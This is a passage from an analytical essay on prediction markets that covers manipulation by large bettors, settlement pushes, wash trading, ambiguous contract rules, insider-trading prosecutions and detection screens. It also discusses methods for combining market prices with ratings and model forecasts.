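The data fit this account. Waiting orders that traders accepted during informative events lost money on average. People with waiting orders also tended to buy contracts below 40 cents and sell those above 60, which helps keep longshots overpriced. But Tetlock left out markets with fewer than ten contracts traded or a spread wider than ten points, so the result is not evidence that prices in markets with almost no trading are reliable.

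### Large bettors

In October 2024, several large accounts bet about $30 million on a Trump victory. Tsang and Yang describe the market's response in *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, using press reports and blockchain records. New money entering Trump YES contracts rose from about $0.1 million a day at the end of September to almost $5 million on October 3. Other traders put money into Harris contracts. The correlation between daily inflows on the two sides, measured over 90 days, rose from about 0.17 to 0.76.

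The market was much harder to move by then. When it was thinnest, $1 million of net buying would have moved a 50-cent price by about 13 cents. By October, the same purchase would have moved it by about a quarter of a cent. At that rate, $30 million of unopposed buying would raise a 50-cent price to about 57 cents. With the slightly earlier estimate of lambda, 0.04 instead of 0.01, the price would reach 77 cents. These calculations are rough because both estimates rely on the tick rule and price impact may not grow in proportion to purchases this large.

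The day before the vote, Trump's price was only about three cents higher on Polymarket than on Kalshi, so any distortion confined to Polymarket was probably small by then. However, Kalshi's traders may have been following Polymarket's price.

Polymarket said the bettor was a French national. He told the *Wall Street Journal* after the election that he had no political aim and had commissioned private polls asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote. If so, his trades carried hidden information, because nobody else had those polls. But Trump's victory doesn't show that the polls were good, since a bettor with no information had about an even chance of picking the winner.

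Rothschild and Sethi studied trades on the prediction market Intrade over the two weeks before the 2012 presidential election. They found that one trader had placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney, losing roughly $4 million. The trader may have believed in Romney's chances, wanted insurance against a Romney victory, or tried to make Romney's campaign look stronger than it was.

The size of such bets shows that someone cared a great deal about the result or the price, but not that they knew anything. How they traded tells us more. Someone with private information wants to buy cheaply, and so has reason to spread purchases out, as the insider in Kyle's model does, and to use whichever exchange has the lowest price. Someone who wants to influence opinion needs other people to notice the price, and so has reason to buy quickly on the best-known exchange and to keep buying whenever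 the price falls. Trading records can therefore help identify a manipulator, but they cannot distinguish an informed bettor from a sincere but mistaken one before the result is known.

### Whether manipulation corrects itself

Many economists have argued that attempts to manipulate a price attract traders who correct it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarises this research. In a model by Hanson and Oprea, a manipulator makes informed trading more profitable and can even make prices more accurate.

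In the earlier example from Kyle's model, an insider could expect to make $100, or $200 if noise trading doubled. If finding out what the contract is worth costs $150, nobody will do it for an expected $100. But if a manipulator doubles the noise, and other traders cannot predict whether the manipulator will buy or sell, someone will pay for the information and the price will become more accurate.

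The argument holds only if other traders know that a manipulator may be active, can discover the contract's value and have enough money to act on it. These conditions have often held. In laboratory markets run by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, other traders anticipated biased orders and discounted them. Rhode and Strumpf studied attempts to move prices in historical Wall Street betting markets, the Iowa market and TradeSports, and found that other traders quickly reversed the effects.

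Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, made trades that moved prices at random in 817 markets, then recorded the prices every hour. Because the price changes were random, any lasting average difference could be attributed to the researchers' trades rather than to news. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later.

Prices were harder to manipulate in markets with more traders, more volume and an outside source of probability estimates. This helps reconcile the experiment with the older work, much of which concerned well-known political markets. It also means a good public rating can protect a market, because traders can see when the price has moved too far from the rating. An obscure contract with no matching rating, like the one on Jeff Bezos at the Super Bowl, may reveal the most private information but also be the easiest to manipulate.

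### Moving the outcome

Traders who bet against mispricing help less when a manipulator can change the outcome. On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. The contract settled on a single reading of a price that combined data from many exchanges.

In an invented example, a trader holds 20,000 YES contracts, and bitcoin is just below its starting price with ten seconds left. The trader buys $500,000 of bitcoin, which lifts it above the starting price, and soon sells it at a loss of 0.1%, or $500. The purchase secures a payout of $20,000 on the contracts.

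Dai and colleagues looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, net order flow in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50% from its earlier level. The increase was 3.9 times as large in the 6% of windows where the contract's price was near 50 cents, since a push is most likely to change the outcome in those windows. In these close windows, about a quarter of the late move in bitcoin's price reversed within ten seconds. A move caused by real news about bitcoin should have lasted.

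The researchers then flagged the 10% of windows with the most unusual late order flow, about 1,600 windows. When that flow went against a side with a 90–100% chance of winning, the side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. This is weaker evidence of manipulation than it sounds, because a burst of late orders will make some favourites lose whatever the traders' motives.

Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts, out of roughly 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the flagged windows and broke even in the rest. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in those flagged windows. But the researchers chose the accounts by their profits, so some may have been lucky.

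Hedging is one innocent explanation, but it doesn't fit the late bursts well. A market maker who has sold YES might buy bitcoin to offset the risk, but would be more likely to buy gradually than all at once at the end. The bursts also reversed the outcome in windows where one side had seemed almost certain to win, when a market maker would have had little risk left to offset.

A rule change provided a better test. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which from August 14 covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. The late surge in order flow largely disappeared, although people trading on news about bitcoin had no reason to stop. Before the change, Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract had shown little sign of manipulation, with a late increase in order flow of only about 7% and no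 reversal.

Accounts that manipulate the settlement can look informed in trading data because the contracts they buy win more often than their prices imply. A test for skilled accounts could easily count them as skilled, although their information was about their own next trade.

### Wash trading and double counting

In a wash trade, one person controls both sides. Someone with two accounts can buy 500 YES contracts in one and 500 NO contracts in the other, for a combined $500. One position must pay out $500, so the person risks nothing apart from any fees. Yet the record shows 500 contracts of volume and, if the YES account was the taker, 500 contracts of net buying.

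Wash trades can also hide real order flow. Suppose genuine takers buy 600 YES contracts and 400 NO, an imbalance of 0.2. If a wash trader adds 500 purchases of each, the imbalance falls to 0.1, so a measure such as VPIN makes the market look half as one-sided as it was.

In a 2025 study cited by Tsang and Yang, researchers at Columbia University looked for groups of Polymarket accounts that traded mainly with one another. They estimated that wash trading made up about a quarter of the exchange's volume over roughly three years, peaking at nearly 60% in December 2024. The estimate is uncertain because the method can mistake some genuine trading for wash trading and miss people who hide their links well. But the share varied so much that a rise in volume may not reflect a rise in real interest.

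Counting blockchain records carelessly can inflate volume even when every trade is genuine. In one of Tsang and Yang's examples, a trader bought 210 Trump NO contracts for $123.90 from two sellers, who received $118.00 and $5.90. The blockchain has a row for each of the three orders, and adding up their amounts gives $247.80.

New contracts also make trading harder to count. In another example, one trader paid $3,960 for 6,000 Biden NO contracts while another paid $2,040 for 6,000 YES contracts. The market took in $6,000, but nobody sold an existing contract. Tsang and Yang therefore report turnover and new money separately. For the Trump market in October 2024, turnover was $391 million and new money was $176 million.

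Double counting does not affect the price, and it barely affects trends if the error stays proportional to volume. But it makes Polymarket look larger than an exchange that counts each trade once.

### What the contract says

A price can be accurate for a contract's exact terms and still mislead people about the event in its title. For example, Kalshi listed a contract on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on its January 2026 earnings call. Netflix had agreed an $83 billion deal with Warner Bros. Discovery in December, according to Fortune (2026), so executives had good reason to discuss the company. The rule required the exact phrase, so the price of YES fell even though co-chief executive Ted Sarandos had said "Warner Brothers". Anyone who read that price as the chance that Netflix would mention the company was misled.

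The rule was narrow in some respects but broad about who could say the phrase. The wording in PredictMarketCap's *What will Netflix, Inc. say during their next earnings call?* allows any Netflix representative to say it, and even the operator of the call. Kalshi's makers lost money to takers who had mostly bought NO, which implies that the contract settled at NO. But Accrue's *Will Netflix say "Warner Bros" during earnings call?* lists a contract for the same call that settled at YES. This was probably another exchange's contract with a different rule, because Accrue shows traders' names and Kalshi's trade data do not.

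The gap between a market's title and its rule can last until settlement, because traders are paid according to the rule and have no reason to correct the gap. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) points out that named sources, end dates, special cases and later clarifications decide the outcome on Polymarket, whatever the title suggests.

When a contract's rule is unclear, traders must also forecast how someone will interpret it. According to *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026), a committee reviews outcomes at Kalshi, while Polymarket accepts a proposed answer unless somebody disputes it within two hours. The two can reach different results, as they did after the 2026 Super Bowl, when traders argued over whether Cardi B's appearance in the halftime show counted as a performance. Kalshi settled at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents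 for YES and 74 for NO, while Polymarket's contract initially resolved to YES and was then disputed, according to another Fortune (2026) report. Calculating a Brier score requires an outcome of 1 or 0, so researchers have to exclude such a contract or choose the outcome themselves.

Some contract rules omit information needed to settle the bet. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excludes a Kalshi contract on the month's "top AI model" because its rule did not name the ranking that would decide the winner. The price therefore partly reflected traders' guesses about which ranking Kalshi would choose.

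A less obvious problem is that a contract's price can fall just because its deadline is closer. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in any month. A contract that pays $1 if it happens within three months should cost about 27 cents (1 − 0.9³). If nothing happens for two months, the price should fall to 10 cents, even though the chance of the event happening next month is still 10%. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) makes the general point that such prices reflect both whether an event will happen and when.

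The same paper explains why Polymarket's reported accuracy of 90.4%, one month before contracts settled, is a poor measure of its ability to warn of events. Polymarket counted a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents. If only 5% of a set of events happen, prices that stay near zero for all of them will be 95% accurate without giving any warning of the events that do happen.

### How ratings go wrong

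Ratings have similar weaknesses, and an outsider cannot correct them by trading. Gallup's 2012 election polls, for example, were slow and out of line with other polls. As *When are prediction market prices most informative?* describes, Gallup interviewed voters over six or seven days and published the next day, so the average answer was about four days old. Its polls put Romney ahead from mid-October, and its last poll had him one point ahead of Obama, who won.

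Averaging several polls reduces the damage from one bad pollster, but only if the polls are weighted sensibly. Gallup published polls daily for much of the campaign. Suppose that in one week it released seven polls showing Romney three points ahead, while seven other firms each released one showing Obama two points ahead. Averaging all 14 polls would put Romney half a point ahead, but counting each firm once would put Obama ahead by 1.4 points.

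People can also manipulate a rating. If two equally rated teams arranged for one to lose five matches in a row to the other, the winner's Elo rating would rise by about 58 points with K = 27. It would then take about 18 honest matches against correctly rated opponents of similar strength to remove half of the excess.

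## Inside information and its price

Some people who place large, well-timed bets already know the answer from inside information, which is non-public knowledge gained through a position of access or trust. In April 2026, US prosecutors began bringing criminal charges over bets based on such information. Public ratings don't contain it, so the strongest hidden signal in a market may come from people who have no right to bet on what they know.

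### The criminal cases

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, Army Master Sergeant Gannon Van Dyke had been involved in planning the raid since about December 8. Prosecutors allege that he opened a Polymarket account on December 26 and made about 13 YES bets on contracts such as whether Maduro would be out by January 31. He allegedly staked $33,034 and made a profit of $409,881.

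On those figures, he paid about 7.5 cents for every dollar he collected, so prices were still very low when he bought. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on December 7. The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* reports that his lawyers say the information was already public. They may also argue that the military's rules on such betting were unclear.

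The other US case concerns Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he used confidential company data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on who would appear in Google's list of the most-searched people of 2025. He allegedly placed new bets after internal data showed the singer D4vd leading (Fortune, 2026). Most traders gave D4vd almost no chance of coming first, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026).

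Israeli authorities indicted a civilian and an army reservist for allegedly using classified wartime information to bet on Polymarket (Mitts and Ofir, *From Iran to Taylor Swift*). The alleged trades came before strikes on Iran, according to Sethi's *Trading on Violence*.

Prosecutors can try to prove what a trader knew by using work records or nondisclosure agreements like the ones Van Dyke signed, but researchers usually have only the trading data.

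### Screening accounts for suspicious bets

Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each account separately in each market, because an insider may know about one event and nothing else. Suppose an account that usually bets $100 spends $8,000 on a merger contract at 12 cents, three hours before the companies announce the deal. All five of their signals would point to it:

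| Signal | In the example |
|---|---|
| Size compared with other traders' bets | Far above a typical bet in that market |
| Size compared with the account's other bets | 80 times its usual stake |
| Profitability | The contracts pay about $66,700 |
| Timing before the event | Three hours |
| Concentration on one side | It bought only YES |

The screen flagged 210,718 combinations of account and market. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time and made an estimated $143 million in unusual profit. In a permutation test, which compares real results with randomly shuffled ones, the win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above chance.

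That number is less decisive than it sounds. Profitability is one of the five signals used to flag bets, so the flagged bets were bound to win more often than others. If the 210,718 bets are independent, the standard deviation of their win rate due to luck is also only about 0.1 percentage points, so even modest skill would produce a result very unlikely to occur by chance.

The screen also flagged more than two accounts per market on average. Sport and cryptocurrency make up about four-fifths of Polymarket's markets, and few people can know those results in advance. Many of the flagged accounts therefore probably belong to traders who are skilled or quick to act on public news.

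Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that they can't rule out coincidence or see a trader's whole portfolio. Someone who buys YES on a war may be protecting an investment in airline shares. The true profit from inside information could be higher or lower than their total of $143 million. They call that figure almost certainly a lower bound, because the screen leaves out positions under $500 and can't catch insiders who keep their bets small, but wrongly flagged accounts push the total up.

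Gómez-Cram and his co-authors used a narrower test, which Nechepurenko describes in full. It flags an account that opened within seven days before an event, traded only on that event, both traded and earned at least $1,000, and stopped trading once the event was settled. Only 1,950 accounts met these conditions. They made an average of about $15,000, or $29 million in total. The test flagged three accounts that had bet on Maduro's removal, and the leading account's profit matched the figure in Van Dyke's indictment to the dollar. The team's separate test for skill had classed all three as lucky, because one event is too few for it to measure skill.

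Even the narrower test can flag innocent people. Nechepurenko lists newcomers drawn in by a big story, people collecting sign-up rewards, and traders who open a new account for each event to protect their privacy. No one has published an estimate of how many of the 1,950 were real insiders.

### The Information Leakage Score

Researchers can also look for leaks in the price itself. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposes the Information Leakage Score, which measures how much of the price's final move came before the news:

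score = (price at the first public report − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

If a contract opens at 20 cents, stands at 50 when the news breaks and settles YES, the score is 30/80, or 0.375. If it settles NO, the score is 30/(−20), or −1.5, because the price had moved away from the outcome. Nechepurenko also interprets scores above 1, but a contract that settles at $1 or $0 can't produce one.

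A contract can score high without a leak. If good polls raise a candidate's price from 50 cents to 75 and the candidate wins, the score is 0.5. A small move can also produce a high score when the price starts near $1. One contract in the study opened at 94 cents, rose to 99.6 before the assumed time of the news and scored 0.93. Nechepurenko therefore excludes contracts that open below 10 cents or above 90, and requires the score to stay similar when the assumed time of the news changes.

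The score did badly in a pilot on 725 contracts about military, regulatory and corporate events. The pilot assumed that the news came 24 hours before settlement. Positive scores were more common in a comparison group, mostly sports contracts, than in the group where insiders seemed more likely. Nechepurenko blames the assumption, since political contracts often settle hours or days after the news. But assuming too late a time should raise the scores, because the price has already reacted by then.

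The calculations may be wrong too. One contract was a bet on whether the Epstein files would name a particular politician. Its score changed from 0.55 to −4.24 when the assumed time of the news moved from 24 hours to six hours before settlement. The contract opened at 17 cents and settled at YES, so under the published formula its score could not have been below −0.20. The pilot is therefore weak evidence for or against the score.

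Most of the best-known insider cases involve contracts on whether something will happen by a deadline, and the original score wasn't designed for them. A later version uses the price one minute before the public learned of the event. But the price of a deadline contract should fall as time passes without the event happening, from 27 cents to 10 in the earlier three-month example. If insiders' buying keeps it at 27 cents until the event happens, the score is zero, even though the price is 17 cents higher than public information would justify.

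For a contract on US forces entering Iran by April 30, 2026, the deadline version gave a score of 0.11, so about a ninth of the move came early. Of 18 related contracts, only this one had suitable data.

### Longshot bets on war

More than half of the large longshot bets on military and defence markets win, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. The group defines these as bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less, so no more than 35% should win if prices are accurate. The Collective chose the bets by size and price without considering whether they made money, which avoids one weakness of the Mitts and Ofir screen. But many of the bets depend on the same few attacks, and in a period with several surprise attacks, people who always bet on war would have done well without inside information.

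The Collective also identified 152 accounts, nicknamed Orcas, that were active in military markets. An Orca bets on only one or two types of market and wins at least 75% of its longshots. Together these accounts won more than $8 million, and Orcas' average return was 132%. Much of that return follows from the definition, since anyone who buys at 35 cents and wins three times in four earns an average return of 114% (0.75/0.35 − 1).

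The timing of their first bets is a more independent clue. More than half of the Orcas placed their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account. They may have joined to bet on inside information, or they may have been newcomers who joined because of the news.

The Collective suspects certain high-volume traders and bots of copying insiders. These accounts bought into Orcas' positions around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. Such copying gives people a reason to pose as insiders. Someone could open a new account, buy 20,000 YES contracts at 10 cents, wait for copiers to push the price to 15 cents and sell to them for a profit of $1,000. Until that sale, the trading record would look as if someone were acting on leaked information.

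### How much sooner prices become right

The main argument for tolerating insiders is that their trades make prices accurate sooner. Everyone can see the price, so trades that move it based on a secret benefit people who would otherwise have learned nothing until the announcement. The gambling-law scholar I. Nelson Rose calls insider trading one of these markets' advantages over conventional predictors, although he finds it "ethically repulsive" (Rose (2026), in *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?*).

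In the best-known cases, this benefit was small. Six new accounts made about $1.2 million from the US-Israeli strike on Iran of February 28, 2026, buying YES at prices as low as 10 cents. One of them first traded 71 minutes before the news, when the market price implied only a 17% chance of a strike. Quartz reports that people had traded over $529 million on the timing of US strikes and the fate of Iran's supreme leader, so the six accounts' purchases were small by comparison.

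An insider's high return is a sign that the price adjusted slowly. A trader can turn 10 cents into a dollar only if the price is still 10 cents when they buy. These cases may be unrepresentative, though, because insiders who moved the price quickly would have earned less and attracted less attention. The price of the contract on Jeff Bezos attending the Super Bowl did fall a long way before the game.

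The value of an early warning also depends on who can use it. If employees' bets reveal that a factory will close, its suppliers can look for other customers. Learning early which singer will top Google's list helps almost nobody except bettors. The target of a raid is among the people with the most to gain from early news of it.

### The objections to insider trading

Insiders often have a duty to keep their information secret. Van Dyke's nondisclosure agreements barred him from revealing classified information about military operations. A defender of insider trading can argue that the wrong is breaking the promise, which the employer should punish and the market can ignore. That argument works for a company that lets its staff bet on when a product will be ready, but it works less well when the employer hasn't agreed, because the market then pays people to break their promises. Some insiders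 have made no promise. A friend who hears about a celebrity's engagement and bets on it may have behaved badly, but probably hasn't broken a legal duty.

The risk of leaking secrets is most serious in military markets. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the Collective, argues that if traders can see suspicious bets in real time, foreign intelligence agencies can too. Such bets can be a useful signal even though a price of 17% is a weak warning and new accounts also bet heavily on many attacks that never happen. Suppose a raid has a 5% chance in any week, and suspicious bets appear before 60% of raids but in only 10% of other weeks. A week with such bets then has a 24% chance of a raid (0.03/0.125). About three in four alarms would be false, but a 24% chance may be enough to make the target move or double the guard.

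Some insiders can also change the outcome. A candidate who bets against themselves can lose on purpose, and an official can delay a decision past a contract's deadline. The reply is that few people have this power, and that for important decisions the winnings are small compared with what is at stake. This is reassuring about wars, but much less so about whether a spokesperson will say a certain word, since the speaker loses nothing by saying it. A ban on betting by people who control the outcome would cover the clearest cases. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, treat corruption-prone contracts as a separate problem from insider trading, which makes sense because the harm would remain even if the trader had no secret information.

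Every dollar an insider wins comes from someone else, usually a person who couldn't have known the secret. If these losses drive other traders away, the market becomes less useful. The total doesn't look large enough to do this across Polymarket. The estimate of $143 million is about 1% of the $13.76 billion in trading that Gómez-Cram and his co-authors counted for 2023 to 2025, which mostly overlaps with the period the estimate covers. Kalshi's single-name markets also grew quickly while makers were losing money to better-informed takers.

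The losses could matter more in some markets. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, trading can stop when too many traders are informed. Insiders can also discourage honest research. An analyst who spends a month studying a possible merger earns less if an employee of one of the companies has already bought the cheap contracts. Insiders may therefore add their own information to the price but reduce how much other people gather.

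Leaked secrets and changed outcomes seem the strongest of these objections, because they harm people who never traded. Other traders also lose money, but their losses may be no worse than those skilled traders inflict legally.

### The law and the exchanges' rules

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, relies mainly on Rule 180.1, which bans fraud in commodity trading. Mitts and Ofir explain that the rule lets people trade on commercial information they obtained lawfully, as long as they don't deceive anyone. For example, a farmer can sell wheat futures after seeing a good harvest in their own fields. The legal question is therefore whether the trader misused information that belonged to someone else.

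The CFTC confirmed in February 2026 that it could apply the rule to prediction markets. Its case against Van Dyke was its first for insider trading over event contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). Earlier cases, against a political candidate and a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast, had ended in modest fines. The CFTC has also brought a civil case against Spagnuolo.

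The Justice Department charged Van Dyke with three criminal violations of the Commodity Exchange Act, each carrying a maximum sentence of ten years, as well as wire fraud and an unlawful monetary transaction. One dispute is whether his contracts were swaps, a type of derivative that the Act covers. His lawyers argued in October that swaps need a direct connection to an economic outcome and called the bets "gambling, not hedging" (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Judge Margaret Garnett asked them to consider Venezuela's oil wealth and said the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of confidential information.

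Prosecutors argue that the contracts "are inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). The judge left the question for the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). Other courts disagree about whether Kalshi's sports contracts are swaps (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets*).

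Mitts and Ofir say that wire fraud requires the misused information to have had commercial value to its owner, and a plan for a raid may have none. Hughes Hubbard's *Marc Weinstein Examines Legal Challenges in Prediction Market Insider Trading Case* discusses a related question, whether confidential military information counts as property. Google's search data should be an easier case, because it belongs to a business.

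The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a smaller role, since most event contracts are probably not securities. The status of contracts on a single company's earnings is less clear, because US law gives the SEC authority over swaps tied to events that directly affect a company's finances.

A 2026 bill in Congress from Representative Ritchie Torres proposes a narrower ban, which would stop federal elected officials, political appointees and congressional staff from trading on inside information. Mitts and Ofir doubt it would have prevented the known cases, because other laws already cover soldiers and the bill would not reach technology workers or celebrities' friends. They would rather the CFTC state that betting on information in breach of a duty of confidence is fraud, whether or not the contract is a security. The Collective wants Congress to ban contracts on military events,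 government actions and elections altogether.

Kalshi and Polymarket announced bans on insider trading on March 23, 2026, although Rose notes that their terms already forbade it. Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated exchange, must monitor trading for fraud. Polymarket says it reported Van Dyke's trades to the US authorities, but its international platform doesn't require customers to identify themselves. Stricter enforcement on Kalshi could therefore push insiders to that platform.

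### What enforcement does to the signal

If insiders make prices much more accurate, banning them should make prices less accurate. The closest evidence comes from the 1,950 accounts that Gómez-Cram and his co-authors flagged. Nechepurenko reports that more trading by these accounts was not associated with significantly smaller pricing errors. This suggests removing them would do little to reduce accuracy in the average market. But the group probably includes many people who had no inside information, and real insiders have the most reason to trade when the price is badly wrong. Either could hide an improvement in accuracy from insider trading.

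Enforcement will also change how the remaining insiders trade. In Kyle's model, an insider already limits purchases to avoid moving the price too far. Fear of arrest is another reason to bet less, to spread the bets across several accounts or to use an old account with an ordinary history. The price would then move less before the news. Large bets from new accounts would become a weaker sign of inside information, because insiders would avoid a pattern that prosecutors can look for.

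People who copy suspected insiders would be the first to notice if enforcement deterred insiders. Suppose 100 of the 500 new accounts that make large bets in a year belong to insiders. If enforcement deters 80 of them and nobody else, 20 of the remaining 420 accounts belong to insiders, and the chance that a copied bet comes from an insider falls from 20% to about 5%.

A ban could improve prices in other ways. Bartlett and O'Hara found that spreads on Kalshi were wider in single-name markets, where insiders are more likely. With fewer insiders, market makers could narrow those spreads, and analysts could keep more of the profit from honest research. Vague rules could make prices worse by scaring off people who research legally, such as the French bettor who said he had commissioned private polls before the 2024 election.

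Researchers could use the charges of April and May 2026 to measure the net effect. They could compare how Brier scores one day before the outcome changed after the charges in contracts where somebody could know the answer, such as product launches, and in contracts where nobody could, such as the weather. If insiders had been improving prices and the charges deterred them, accuracy should have fallen in the first group relative to the second.

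## Combining trading data with ratings

Someone who has both a market price and a rating for the same event doesn't have to choose between them. A common way to combine them is a weighted average of their log-odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w × ln(m/(1 − m)) + (1 − w) × ln(r/(1 − r))

Here m is the probability implied by the market, r is the rating's forecast, w is the weight on the market and p is the combined forecast. If the price implies a 60% chance and the rating implies 70%, the log-odds are 0.405 and 0.847. With a weight of 0.9 on the market and 0.1 on the rating, the average is 0.45, which converts back to about 61%. With equal weights, the average is 0.63, or about 65%.

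Averaging the percentages directly gives almost the same answers here, but the two methods differ for unlikely events. If the price implies 2% and the rating 20%, the ordinary average is 11% and the log-odds average is 6.7%. The rating's odds are about 12 times the market's, and the log-odds average multiplies the market's odds by the square root of that ratio, about 3.5.

Two forecasts must cover the same outcome before they can be averaged. An Elo expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it needs to be converted to a win probability before it is averaged with the price of a contract that pays only for a win.

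### Estimating the weights

The weights should come from past events. A forecaster collects m, r and the result for each event, then chooses the value of w between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest log-loss. A logistic regression can also estimate the weights, with a separate coefficient for each forecast, and it can include net order flow as a third term.

Estimating w precisely takes a lot of data. If the price and the rating typically differ by seven percentage points on events near 50%, the standard error of w is about 7/√n, where n is the number of events. After 100 events it is 0.7, too large to distinguish a weight of 0 from a weight of 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 5,000 events. The weights of 0% and 100% on the odds in some Grand Slam tennis tournaments therefore reveal very little, because each was fitted to only 127 matches.

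The forecaster also has to test the weights on new events. On the events used for fitting, the best mix can never score worse than the market alone, because w = 1 is one of the options, so a small gain on those events doesn't prove that adding the ratings improves the forecast.

Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, combined closing odds with a model that estimated each club's attack and defence from past goals. The model's best weight was zero in the 2,280 Italian league matches used to fit the weights, and every increase in its weight also made the forecast worse in 2,660 later matches. A second model, based on shots on target, received a weight of 35% when combined with the goals model, but zero when combined with the closing odds. The shots added information to the goals model, but the odds already reflected it. Whelan similarly found only a tiny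 gain from adding Elo ratings to football odds.

Other forecasts may improve more on the market price for contracts on politics and economics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested a news-searching AI system on 322 actively traded contracts, at five dates each. The best mix put 67% of the weight on the price and 33% on the system. Its Brier score was 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price alone and 0.126 for the system alone. The weaker forecast helped because its errors differed from the market's.

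*ForecastGym* (2026) found no such benefit from averaging four AI models' forecasts with market prices. The price alone had a Brier score of 0.176 (lower is better), compared with 0.179 for a mix with 20% weight on the models and 0.189 for an equal mix. A smaller weight on the models wouldn't have helped either. Because these mixes average the probabilities directly, the Brier score is a quadratic function of the weight, and the curve through the published scores rises as soon as the weight is above zero.

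*TimeSeek* (2026) points out that simple averages often hold up well when the right weights are uncertain. That is sensible advice for combining two ratings of similar quality, but riskier for combining a rating with a busy market, where equal weights can lose much of the market's advantage.

### Benter's horse-racing method

In 1994 the professional gambler William Benter described a betting system that combined a computer model with the public odds and had made money over five years. The method has two steps. A handicapping model first estimates each horse's chance from facts such as its past performances, its jockey and the race conditions, without using the odds. A second regression then combines the model's estimates with the chances implied by the betting pool. Each horse's combined chance is proportional to

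f^α × π^β

where f is the model's estimate, π is the public's, and the regression chooses α and β to fit past results. The second step should use races that played no part in the first. A model looks too accurate on the races used to build it, and would receive too much weight.

The exponents don't have to add up to 1. A total above 1 makes the combined forecast more confident than an average, which makes sense when two sources with different evidence agree. In this invented race, α is 0.4 and β is 0.7:

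| Horse | Model | Public | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 44.6% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 36.4% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 19.0% |

If the operator keeps 17% of the pool, a winning $1 bet on horse A returns 0.83/0.40, or about $2.08. The bet is worth $1.04 on average according to the model alone, which makes it look profitable, but 93 cents according to the combined forecast. Someone who relies on the model alone will tend to bet on horses it overrates.

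The combination can do better than either part alone because each contains something the other lacks. A computer weighs dozens of facts about every horse the same way, which few bettors manage. Bettors may know things missing from the database, such as how a horse looks before the race or what its stable expects. Pitcan's football models had less to add to the odds because they used only goals or shots, and the closing odds probably already reflected bets by people with similar models.

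### Ratings built from odds

Odds can also be an input to a rating. The odds on a single match depend on both teams, home advantage and the latest team news, so they don't directly show how strong either team is. To estimate that strength, Wunderlich and Memmert (2018), in *The Betting Odds Rating System*, replaced the match result in the Elo formula with the result implied by the odds before kick-off. The implied result is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw.

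In the earlier example, the 1700-rated home side's expected result was 0.64 according to Elo, ignoring home advantage, and 0.67 according to the market. Wunderlich and Memmert set the update factor K at 175, so the home side would gain 175 × 0.03, or about 5 points, even if it lost.

The best K for ordinary results was only 14, because a single result depends so much on luck. At that value, one result closes about 2% of the gap between a team's rating and its true strength, on average. With K at 175, one match between equal teams closes about a quarter of the gap between a team's rating and the strength implied by its odds.

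The data covered 14,931 matches over ten seasons in the top English, German, Spanish and Italian leagues and the European cups. Wunderlich and Memmert used the first two seasons to establish the ratings, the next three to turn rating differences into probabilities, and the last five to score the forecasts. The scores are log-losses in base 2. A forecast that gave each result a one-third chance would score 1.585.

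| Forecast | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| Odds for the match itself | 1.380 |
| Elo updated from odds | 1.391 |
| Elo updated from goal margins | 1.401 |
| Elo updated from results | 1.403 |

Updating Elo ratings from betting odds closed half the gap in forecast accuracy between ordinary Elo and the match odds. The odds before a match were therefore a better guide to the teams' later performance than the result was. Wunderlich and Memmert chose Elo's update factor, K, using the forecasts' scores, which could make the ratings look more accurate than they are. But the odds-based version still forecast significantly better than the goal-based one with K as low as 30 or as high as 400.

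Two examples show how the ratings can differ. When Borussia Dortmund were bottom of the German league in February 2015, their results-based rating had fallen by almost 100 points, but their odds-based rating had barely moved. The team finished second and third in the next two seasons. When Leicester City unexpectedly won the English title in 2016, their results-based rating rose by about 130 points and their odds-based rating by about 60. Leicester came 12th the following year. Wunderlich and Memmert chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't test whether odds-based ratings are generally more accurate.

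The team strength estimated this way is hidden because nobody can observe it directly, but bettors may not need private information to judge it. They could have seen from public match statistics that Dortmund were playing better than their results suggested.

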